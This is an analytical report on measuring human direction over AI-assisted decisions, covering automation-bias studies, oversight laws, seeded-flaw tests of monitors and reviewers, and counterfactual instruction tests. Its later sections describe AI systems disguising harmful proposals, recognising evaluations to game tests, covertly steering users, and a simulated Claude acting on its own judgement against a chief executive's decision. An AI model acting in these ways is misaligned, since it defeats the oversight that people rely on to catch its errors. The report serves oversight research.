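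An official would sign the contract after Diella had helped to define the job, cap the price and assess the offers. If officials nearly always chose the bid that Diella rated highest, humans would make very few of the choices even though they signed every contract. The manual check could prevent this if losing bidders used it and somebody had the power to act on what they found. The Court's conditions also include a clear legal basis, human oversight, and the ability to suspend a system if someone may have manipulated its data, according to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026).

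### Algorithms on company boards

Deep Knowledge Ventures, a venture capital firm in Hong Kong, announced in May 2014 that it had appointed an algorithm called VITAL to its board. VITAL analysed data on biotechnology companies, and journalists reported that it would vote on investments like any other member. An algorithm could not legally be a director in Hong Kong, so the firm treated VITAL as a member with observer status. The human directors made and signed the investment decisions.

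VITAL still had some power. Dmitry Kaminskiy, the firm's managing partner, later said that the board had agreed not to invest in any company without VITAL's support. This amounted to a veto, which is more powerful than one vote among several. But the directors could have ended the agreement at any time, so VITAL's power depended on their continued trust in it.

Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, went further in October 2025 by announcing an AI system called SKAI as a voting member of its board. But a single vote changes the result only when the other directors are almost evenly split, so the informal rule in Hong Kong probably gave VITAL more influence than a formal vote gives SKAI.

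### How often do people overrule algorithms?

How office-holders respond to AI advice matters more than who they are. There is some evidence that, in a few public systems, they almost never reject it. From 2014, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, found in *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015) that they did so in only 0.58% of cases.

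One reason that humans who hold legal authority may have little influence over decisions is that they lack the time to consider them. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months with the help of software that flagged mismatches between diagnoses and treatments. The doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, or about 100 hours in total. Cigna disputed the account and said that the system sped up payment for routine procedures. If ProPublica's figures are right, doctors signed every rejection but can hardly ever have read the patient's file.

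People may rarely overrule advice because it is good, so a low rate of overruling does not prove rubber-stamping. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 companies that introduced a test to rate applicants for low-skilled service jobs as green, yellow or red. Managers could still hire a yellow applicant ahead of a green one. After the companies introduced the test, new staff stayed about 15% longer. Managers who made more exceptions to the ratings hired staff who left sooner, which suggests that the exceptions mostly reflected the managers' biases or mistakes.

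Child-protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used their discretion better. An algorithm there scores calls about possible abuse or neglect, and staff decide which calls to investigate. For a time, a technical fault meant that some of the scores staff saw were wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault. They had other information, including what the caller had said, and could notice when the score didn't fit.

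The hardest cases are those in which the adviser is usually right. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but the researchers had made 12 of the next 40 wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the right answer.

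| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the advice was correct, so someone watching them on an ordinary day would have seen little benefit from experience. When the advice was wrong, the most experienced group did more than twice as well as the least experienced, but still chose wrongly more than half the time.

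More recent studies find similar effects with language models. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave six cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all been trained to use AI. Doctors who saw advice with deliberate errors in three cases scored 73% on their diagnoses, compared with 85% for those who saw advice without errors. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people choose between job candidates. Without AI advice, people chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When a simulated AI system favoured one race, they followed its preference up to 90% of the time.

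Judges may be more independent. *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge saw an algorithm's risk assessment in randomly selected bail cases. Seeing it did not make the judge's decisions about cash bail more accurate, and replacing the judge with the algorithm would have made them worse. This is encouraging for human direction.

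People also change how they supervise as they gain experience. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users of its programming agent let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. They had moved from approving each step to watching for problems. These programmers could see whether their software worked. An official who never learns what happened to an applicant may not develop the same skill.

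The studies suggest that people overrule algorithms usefully when they have time, information of their own and some feedback on the results. A count of human office-holders doesn't measure any of these conditions. How often people overrule algorithms is a better guide, but only tests with deliberately bad proposals can show whether they reject the right ones.

### When does a score count as the decision?

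Courts have had to decide whether a decision counts as human when a person signs it. The most useful case is *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided on 7 December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A woman who had been refused a loan asked it for information about her score. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general account of its method, but withheld the weighting of the factors as a trade secret.

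Her case depended on Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them. SCHUFA argued that it only produced a number and that the bank made the decision. The Court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. According to the German court that had referred the case, banks refused almost every consumer loan application from people with low scores.

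The Court wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal had counted as the decision, the woman could have asked the bank for an explanation, but the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA knew, but would have had no duty to tell her.

Suppose a bank receives 200 applications with low scores and its loan officers refuse 196 of them. That alone doesn't show that the officers drew strongly on the score, because they might have refused most of these people anyway for the unpaid bills in their files. The bank could test this by giving the same 200 files, without the scores, to other officers. If they refused 190, the score made little difference, but if they refused only 80, it accounted for roughly 116 of the refusals. The Court didn't require such an experiment or set a percentage, so national courts have to judge what "strongly" means.

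Examining what a human changed in a decision comes much closer to measuring human direction than checking who holds the office. The same test could be applied to an Albanian procurement officer or a company director, though the ruling covers neither. Article 22 of the GDPR protects individuals and their personal data, so it wouldn't apply to an AI system's choice of where to build a data centre. It also has exceptions, such as when the person has given explicit consent. The person can then ask for a human to intervene, but that human might rely on the same score.

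### Laws that require human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies from around the world. Some restricted decisions made solely by algorithms, some required that officials be able to overrule the algorithm, and some demanded "meaningful" human involvement. Green found that most of them assumed people could judge when an algorithm was wrong, although experiments showed that people did this poorly. He also argued that the policies could do harm, because they let governments adopt faulty algorithms on the promise that a human would catch the errors, and then blame the human for them.

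Green proposed that an agency should have to show, before using an algorithm, that it suits the task and that evidence supports the planned form of oversight. Under his proposal, the public could then review and reject the plan. His review predates the wide use of language models, but the more recent experiments give little reason to think that people have become better at overseeing algorithms.

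The newer rules differ in how much they ask of the human.

| Rule | What it covers | What the human must do |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decisions with serious effects, including scores on which others draw strongly | Intervene if the person asks, where an exception allows the decision |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk AI systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring | Understand the system's limits, watch for over-reliance, and be able to override or stop it |
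| California's privacy regulations | Automated decisions on matters such as jobs, loans and housing | Know how to interpret the output, analyse it with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision |
| California's 2026 legislation on AI-only firing | Employers that rely solely on an automated system to dismiss staff | Take some part in the decision |

Article 14 was due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. California's privacy regulations require businesses to comply from January 2027.

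A warehouse manager might receive 500 AI recommendations a year to dismiss someone, glance at each name and approve them all. A ban on relying "solely" on AI might not cover her, since she could say that she took part. The bill that California's governor vetoed in October 2025 would have gone further by requiring someone to review other evidence, such as the worker's personnel file, where an employer relied mainly on the system's output. The manager would fail the test in the privacy regulations, because she analysed nothing. Under the reasoning in *SCHUFA*, the AI's recommendation would probably count as the decision.

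Article 14 of the AI Act deals mainly with how the developer designs the system, so a working override button and clear instructions could satisfy much of it even if the manager never pressed the button. The Act separately requires the employer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither duty sets a minimum for how often a competent person should disagree with the system, and it is hard to see how a law could set one.

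### Why keep people in office if they mostly approve?

An office-holder who approves nearly everything can still be useful, partly because she can be held liable. A director can lose her money, her job or, for some offences, her freedom, so she has a motive to ask questions before she signs. An AI agent has none of these things to lose. Without a human in the post, an injured party might be able to sue only a company with no money.

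The motive helps only if she can act on it. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs a crash, for a person who takes the blame for a system she had little power to control. Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, likewise expect reviewers of machine proposals to stay responsible on paper while it becomes hard to find out who was responsible in practice. They offer a formula for this but no data, and the formula largely assumes the result. Cigna's doctors are better evidence, since nobody can take real responsibility for a medical judgement made in 1.2 seconds.

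Human officeholders also matter for appeals, because someone wrongly refused a benefit needs to reach a person with the authority to reverse the decision. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, used automated income averaging to claim back welfare payments and largely removed the staff who had checked the figures. A federal judge later found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. Ministers and senior officials were human throughout, so counting human-held offices would not have revealed the problem. But human judges could hear the victims' cases, and the government conceded in 2019 that a debt calculated this way had no legal basis.

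The strongest argument that human officeholders matter concerns rare cases. Kulveit and colleagues point out that officials apply laws with discretion, and that police and soldiers can refuse orders, which limits what even a dictator can do. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm and told his superiors so. A record of his previous shifts would not have shown why it mattered to have a person in his job.

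An official can be worth employing even if she seldom catches anything. Suppose she costs 100,000 a year and approves 10,000 decisions, one of which would cause 20 million in damage. She pays for herself if she has more than a 0.5% chance of stopping that decision. Even the inexperienced radiologists did far better than 0.5% when the advice they received was wrong. But 12 of the 40 suggestions they received were wrong, and people are worse at noticing errors that almost never occur. An AI system trying to get a harmful proposal approved could also write it to look like the other 9,999.

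An official's power to refuse an AI's decision can weaken if the official stops practising the skills needed to judge it. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations at four Polish centres before and after doctors there began using AI to spot growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth 28.4% of the time before the change and 22.4% afterwards. The drop came after only a few months of AI use, though the study was not randomised, so something else may have caused it.

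Kulveit and colleagues add that officials may come to need AI even to review what AI has done. A government that wanted its officials to be able to refuse an AI's recommendations would have to give them independent sources of information and protect them from dismissal for refusing. It could also have them decide some cases unaided before seeing the AI's recommendation, much as airline pilots practise flying by hand.

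## What would show whether humans still direct outcomes?

People could hold nearly all the capital, compute and legal authority in an economy and still decide very little, so some researchers want to measure decisions instead of holdings. The simplest measures track how much AI does. Others test whether people would catch a bad decision, or whether they could get a different decision if they asked for one. These tests are harder to run but come closer to measuring whether people direct outcomes.

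### Counting what AI does

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, how much AI systems spend without supervision, and the complexity of legislation. They propose these as research directions and give no figures.

Economists already track labour's share of GDP, which has stayed near 60% in the United States for over a century. Kulveit and colleagues want AI counted separately from both labour and capital. National accounts treat AI systems as software, so most of the income AI generates appears as the profit of the companies that own or use it. Statisticians could estimate what firms pay for AI, but those payments are a poor measure of how much work AI does. Suppose AI completes 90% of an accounting firm's tasks for a fee equal to 5% of the value of the firm's work. If competition then halves the fee, AI's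 share measured by payments falls to 2.5%, although it does the same work. Even the 90% share of tasks would not show that humans had lost influence if the firm's owner still chose its clients and set its standards.

The fraction of major corporate decisions made by AI would better show whether humans still direct outcomes, but it is hard to measure. McKinsey's survey figures show how many organisations use agents, not who makes their major decisions. Anthropic estimates that Claude leads 26% of its research, but that figure covers tasks at a single company. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose surveying staff about AI's role each time an AI developer makes a high-stakes decision, such as starting a large training run.

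Staff could honestly disagree about whether humans still direct a firm's outcomes. Suppose an AI system screens 400 companies that the firm might buy and recommends three, and the board picks one of those. The board has made the decision, but the AI has ruled out 397 options. People are also poor judges of what influenced them. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents property listings with manipulated prices. The prices swayed the agents as much as they swayed students, but the agents mostly denied it and said they had relied on their professional judgement.

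A simple count also gives the choice of an envelope supplier the same weight as the closure of a factory. Shu and Wei define a party's control in a way that avoids this:

$$\text{control} = \lambda \times \iota \times \rho \times \varphi$$

Here $\lambda$ is the number of decisions the party makes in a given time, $\iota$ is their average impact, $\rho$ is the number of places where each one takes effect, and $\varphi$ is the fraction the party can carry out without anyone substantively reversing them. Suppose an AI system makes 10,000 decisions a month with an impact of 1 each, and a director makes one with an impact of 20,000. If $\rho$ and $\varphi$ are 1 for both, the director makes 0.01% of the decisions but has two thirds of the control. Shu and Wei have no data, and anyone using the formula would have to put a number on the impact of decisions such as closing a factory.

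Spending leaves better records. In an experiment at Anthropic, 69 AI agents bought and sold people's belongings, completing 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Across a whole economy, banks know which account paid for something, but often not whether a person or a program chose to buy it. "Unsupervised" spending is also hard to define. If a manager approves a $1 million advertising budget and an agent spends it in 50,000 auctions, the definition determines whether she supervised all of the spending or none of it. Spending can also be unsupervised and still do what a person wants, as when a standing order pays a tenant's rent.

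Kulveit and colleagues suggest the complexity of legislation as a proxy for whether people can understand the law. Researchers can already measure that complexity, as Katz and Bommarito (2014) did in *Measuring the Complexity of the Law* when they compared parts of the United States Code by their structure, their language and the links between them. But laws also grow more complex because of lobbying and compromise between humans, and a simple law could give AI more power than a complicated one, for example by letting an AI-run agency set whatever rules it considers appropriate.

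### Testing the people who check

Pistillo and colleagues propose measures that show more about whether human checks work. They designed the measures for AI developers and want an American federal centre to turn them into a reporting standard.

The main proposal is the seeded-flaw test. Testers place deliberately flawed items among the real work of AI agents, such as a code change that would let an attacker in, and count how many get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. In a version for senior staff, testers submit flawed proposals to the people who authorise major decisions and count how many they reject. Similar tests are routine in other fields. American airport security projects fake images of weapons onto screeners' X-ray feeds, and medical laboratories must analyse samples whose contents the examiners already know.

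Testing only the human reviewers would overstate how many flaws the company catches, because reviewers see only what the monitors flag. Suppose testers plant 100 flaws, the monitors flag 90, and the reviewers recognise 81 of those. The reviewers have caught 90% of the flaws they saw, but the company has caught only 81% of the flaws planted.

Pistillo and colleagues' organisation, Apollo Research, has tested automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI in this way, but they report that nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers behind those monitors. Letting AI do the final review would not obviously be safer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents reviewing their own papers mostly gave a "weak reject", while human experts rejected the same papers without hesitation.

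A seeded-flaw score also needs a human baseline, and *SciΠvot* (2026) offers one for research decisions. Thirteen doctoral students and postdocs read the records of projects they had never worked on, with an AI assistant to explain them. They then tried to pick which of two plans matched a senior researcher's correction. They were right in 182 of 248 cases (73%), compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Someone who knew the answer 47% of the time and guessed otherwise would score about the same. An approver who misses a quarter of subtle flaws may therefore be attentive but new to the project.

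Pistillo and colleagues also want companies to list the decisions that only people may make, which could include approving an expensive training run, deploying a model and weakening the oversight of agents. Companies would then report every case in which an agent made one of these decisions. Chan and colleagues instead use a list of what AI systems may do at each level of human approval, including no approval. Comparing the two lists would expose gaps. If neither covered who can change a monitor's settings, for example, an agent might be able to change them without breaking a rule.

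Another measure is how much compute agents can allocate to experiments without approval, alone or in coordinated groups. Pistillo and colleagues would consider this together with how much of the work AI leads, because an agent that only makes code run faster can do less with spare chips than one that designs new models. They would also flag any line of research in which AI leads every task. In a warehouse business, the equivalent measure would be how much money agents could spend without asking.

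The last measure is the time from an agent's action to an effective human response. Pistillo and colleagues divide it into the time until a monitor raises an alert, the time until a person reviews it, and the time until that person fixes the problem. In the OpenAI case where a run continued for two and a half hours after review began, a faster monitor could have saved at most 15 minutes.

Response times could also lengthen suddenly. People at Anthropic review about 50 transcripts a week, so 5,000 alerts from one incident would take them about 100 weeks to review at that pace. Reviewers would presumably work faster in an emergency, but Pistillo and colleagues think governments could use a growing delay to detect when a company's human checks were failing.

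### Why a low override rate is ambiguous

Counting how often approvers reject real proposals takes much less work than planting false ones. But a low rejection rate may mean either that the proposals are good or that nobody is reading them.

Let $b$ be the fraction of proposals that are bad, $h$ the fraction of bad proposals that approvers reject, and $f$ the fraction of good proposals that they reject by mistake. The override rate is then

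$$r = bh + (1-b)f$$

Knowing only $r$ leaves three unknowns. A seeded-flaw test estimates $h$, and planting proposals known to be good estimates $f$. The fraction of bad proposals follows:

$$b = \frac{r-f}{h-f}$$

The table applies this to two imaginary approvers who each reject 1% of proposals.

| | Attentive approver | Inattentive approver |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate ($r$) | 1% | 1% |
| Planted bad proposals rejected ($h$) | 80% | 10% |
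| Planted good proposals rejected ($f$) | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Bad proposals per 1,000 | about 10 | about 82 |
| Bad proposals that go ahead, per 1,000 | about 2 | about 73 |

The calculation works only if real flaws are as easy to notice as planted ones, so testers should plant some flaws that are hard to notice. Hiring better approvers may not help catch these. The Transmitter describes a study of 50 professional readers of breast scans, in which the six most skilled became significantly worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used an automated aid.

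Chan and colleagues suggest comparing the rate of defects in AI-produced work at different levels of oversight. If closely reviewed work had no fewer defects than work that hardly anyone had read, the reviewers would be adding little. But this comparison counts only the defects that are eventually discovered, and companies may send their riskiest work to the strictest reviewers.

### What happens to individual users

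AI could also weaken human direction by distorting what people believe and want before they decide. *Who's in Charge?*, by two Anthropic researchers and two co-authors of *Gradual Disempowerment*, looks for this in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Claude models classified and summarized the conversations, which protected users' privacy.

The study considers people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Someone deciding whether to support a development in a forest might wrongly believe the land is scrub, adopt the chatbot's priorities without noticing, or send an AI-written comment that misstates her view. Transcripts rarely reveal a person's values, so the study mostly measures the potential for disempowerment and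 looks separately for signs that it happened, such as regret.

| What the study looked for | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | about 8% |
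| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in software development | below 1% |

In a typical severe case, a chatbot kept confirming a user's belief that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting him. Some users sent romantic partners messages that Claude had written, then regretted it. The study found no sign that users had adopted value judgements that weren't their own, but people may not notice such a change, or may never return to tell the chatbot about it.

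In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The cause is unclear, because the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed. Users rated conversations with such potential more highly than others, so customer satisfaction would be a poor way to detect the problem.

These rates can't be added up into a measure for a whole economy. The study gives every conversation the same weight, so a finance minister's question about the budget counts as much as a teenager's question about a breakup. Software development made up about 40% of conversations and looked safe because programmers can hand over many decisions without acquiring false beliefs or betraying their values, but that kind of delegation is central to gradual disempowerment. When one company's AI system buys from another's,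 there may also be no human user to study.

Even if people all thought clearly and acted on their own values, competition could still produce results that few of them wanted. Something similar can happen among AI systems. In research published on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents. Testing each agent separately could miss this.

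### Changing the instruction

The most direct test of human direction is to change an instruction and see whether the outcome follows. If $Y_0$ is what would have happened without the new instruction, $Y_1$ is what happens with it, and $T$ is what the person asked for, then

$$D = \frac{Y_1 - Y_0}{T - Y_0}$$

$D$ is 1 if an owner gets the whole change she asks for, and 0 if asking makes no difference. Suppose a woman owns 40 warehouses and tells the AI system that runs them to turn 20 into housing. It converts 18. If it would have converted none without her instruction, $D$ is 18/20, or 0.9. If rising house prices would have led it to convert 12 anyway, her instruction added 6 of the 8 extra conversions she wanted, and $D$ is 6/8, or 0.75.

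Nobody can observe what would have happened without the instruction. An owner with many similar sites could give the new instruction at half of them, chosen at random, and use the rest for comparison. AI researchers already run experiments of this kind on a small scale. *prism automating science of evals research* describes Prism, a system that changes one feature of a test for AI models, reruns the test and checks whether the model behaves differently.

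The new instruction has to be one the AI wouldn't predict from the owner's past choices, because an agent that matched only her past wishes would pass any test that repeated her old instructions. Michael Schrage, whose work the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy describes, warns that an agent perfectly aligned with what someone wanted yesterday can keep her from changing.

The test must also specify whose instruction counts. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) reports on an Anthropic simulation in which Claude warned that a new model appeared to have failed a safety test. A simulated version of Anthropic's chief executive rejected the concern, but that didn't stop Claude from later helping an employee who wanted to challenge what looked like a cover-up. Many people would think Claude acted well. Calculating $D$ for the chief executive would also require a run in which he accepted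 the warning.

Researchers can reverse the test to see whether AI directs people. In a trial by Anthropic researchers that Pistillo and colleagues cite, each person's AI agent had secret instructions to favour one option, and people chose that option 86% of the time. How worrying this is depends on how often they would have chosen it without the agent.

Few owners would convert warehouses just to run an experiment, so most tests would have to use changes that people want anyway, or small ones that are easy to undo. Events such as a change of owner can also serve as tests. OpenAI's restrictions on Astra did so when they shifted its chips to other models within days. But small tests can't rule out that an AI system would follow small instructions and resist large ones.

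A firm could also score 0.9 even if competition made the change too expensive for its owner ever to request. Testers should therefore record what each change costs as well as whether it happens.

For a whole country, the closest test is to compare what people want with what the government then does. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) made this comparison for 1,779 proposed policy changes in the United States. It found that the preferences of average citizens had almost no independent effect after accounting for those of the rich and of interest groups. Critics replied that rich and middle-income Americans agree on most policies, which makes their influence hard to separate. The data predate modern AI, so even if average citizens had very little measured influence in an AI-run economy, that might not be new. Humans would also still be directing policy if it followed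 the wishes of the rich.

### Four firms with human owners

The table compares four imaginary firms, each with 40 warehouses and a woman registered as the sole owner. The AI decision share is the fraction of decisions in which an AI system chooses the option that goes ahead. Testers give 20 flawed proposals to the people responsible for approving them. In the counterfactual test, the registered owner asks for 20 conversions that would not otherwise happen.

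| | Run by its owner | Delegated, with tested overrides | Delegated, with routine approval | Held by a nominee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human ownership share | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Human office share | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| AI decision share | 5% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Planted flaws rejected | 15 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Conversions after the owner asks | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20, or 19 if the AI follows instructions | 0 of 20 |

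The ownership and office shares are identical for all four firms. The AI decision share separates the firm run by its owner from the other three, but it groups the firm with tested overrides with the nominee's firm. It also depends on how decisions are attributed. If each decision were attributed to whoever signed it, the firm with routine approval would have an AI decision share of 0% and would appear more human-directed than the firm whose staff check only the important cases.

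The firm with routine approval could have two very different results in the last row, depending on its AI system. If the AI follows instructions, the owner gets nearly everything she requests, but if it has fixed goals, her request barely changes what it does. In either case, the approvers would probably miss a harmful proposal. The seeded-flaw test measures whether people could stop the AI when it goes wrong, while the counterfactual test measures whether it responds to them now. People can therefore direct a firm with a loyal AI and careless approvers well, but only until the AI changes.

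In the last firm, the registered owner has signed away her votes. If testers asked the party that now holds them to give the instruction, they might get 19 conversions. That would show high human direction if the party were a person or acted for people, but if it were another AI-run company with no human owner, no human would be directing the firm.

Twenty flaws are enough to distinguish the second firm from the third, but not the second from the first. A result of 17 out of 20 is consistent with a true rate of about 62% to 97%, and a result of 2 out of 20 with a true rate of about 1% to 32%.

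### What happens once the measures matter

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s that a statistical pattern tends to break down once governments rely on it for control. If regulators allowed AI management only in firms that did well on these measures, managers would have a reason to raise their firms' scores without giving humans more control over outcomes.

Some of the measures would be easy to manipulate. If a law required approvers to reject 5% of proposals, they could choose that 5% at random. A company could keep its AI decision share low by having someone click "approve" on each choice. It could reduce unsupervised spending by setting an approval threshold of $1,000 and letting agents place $900 orders. Response times would improve if the company made its monitors less sensitive, because fewer alerts would mean a shorter queue.

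Seeded-flaw tests are harder to cheat on if outsiders choose the flaws and the timing. A company that tested itself could plant obvious mistakes, warn its approvers or assign its best staff that week. Even without cheating, scores probably overstate performance, as Pistillo and colleagues note, because people behave differently when they suspect a test. American rules address the same temptation in medical laboratories by requiring them to treat test samples like patients' samples and forbidding them to send test samples to another laboratory for analysis.

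AI systems might also learn to manipulate the tests. Chan and colleagues point out that advanced models increasingly recognise when someone is evaluating them. A system that could spot planted proposals might help approvers reject those but say nothing about real problems. It might also carry out small test instructions faithfully because it expected the results to determine how much freedom it got.

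Chan and colleagues recommend combining measures, since each can compensate for weaknesses in the others. A sudden fall in alerts would be reassuring if seeded-flaw scores held steady, but suspicious if those scores also fell. They also warn that companies may publish only their good results. They suggest that companies report commercially sensitive figures confidentially to auditors or governments, although the public would then have to trust whoever saw them. Companies would have less reason to manipulate a measure if it were used only to decide where inspectors should look, and not whether a firm may operate.

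### Reading the shares beside the tests

Records of who owns firms and who holds office give testers a place to start, because they show who is supposed to be able to give instructions. For example, testers might find that when a nominee who is the registered owner of a firm asks it for housing, nothing happens. Without the register, they wouldn't have known whose instructions to test.

The shares can also turn results from individual firms into an estimate for an economy. Suppose the firm run by its owner represents 10% of all capital, firms with tested overrides 20%, firms with routine approval and a fixed-goal AI 60%, and nominees' firms with no human behind them 10%. The average result of the counterfactual test, weighted by capital, is

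$$0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.33$$

The register would show 100% human ownership in the same economy. To get the 0.33 average, researchers would need a representative sample of firms to take part, but the most willing firms might be those that expected to pass. Weighting by compute could change the average if the firms with the most chips were also the least responsive.

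A good test result can depend on an AI system's goodwill. If a company with no human owner did whatever its human neighbours asked, it would pass the counterfactual test, but unlike a human owner, they would have no legal right to replace its AI if it stopped complying. When a firm with a real owner fails the test, she can retrain the approvers, change the AI system or sell the business, provided she finds out in time. If nobody owns the firm, people may have to pass a law before they can make such changes.
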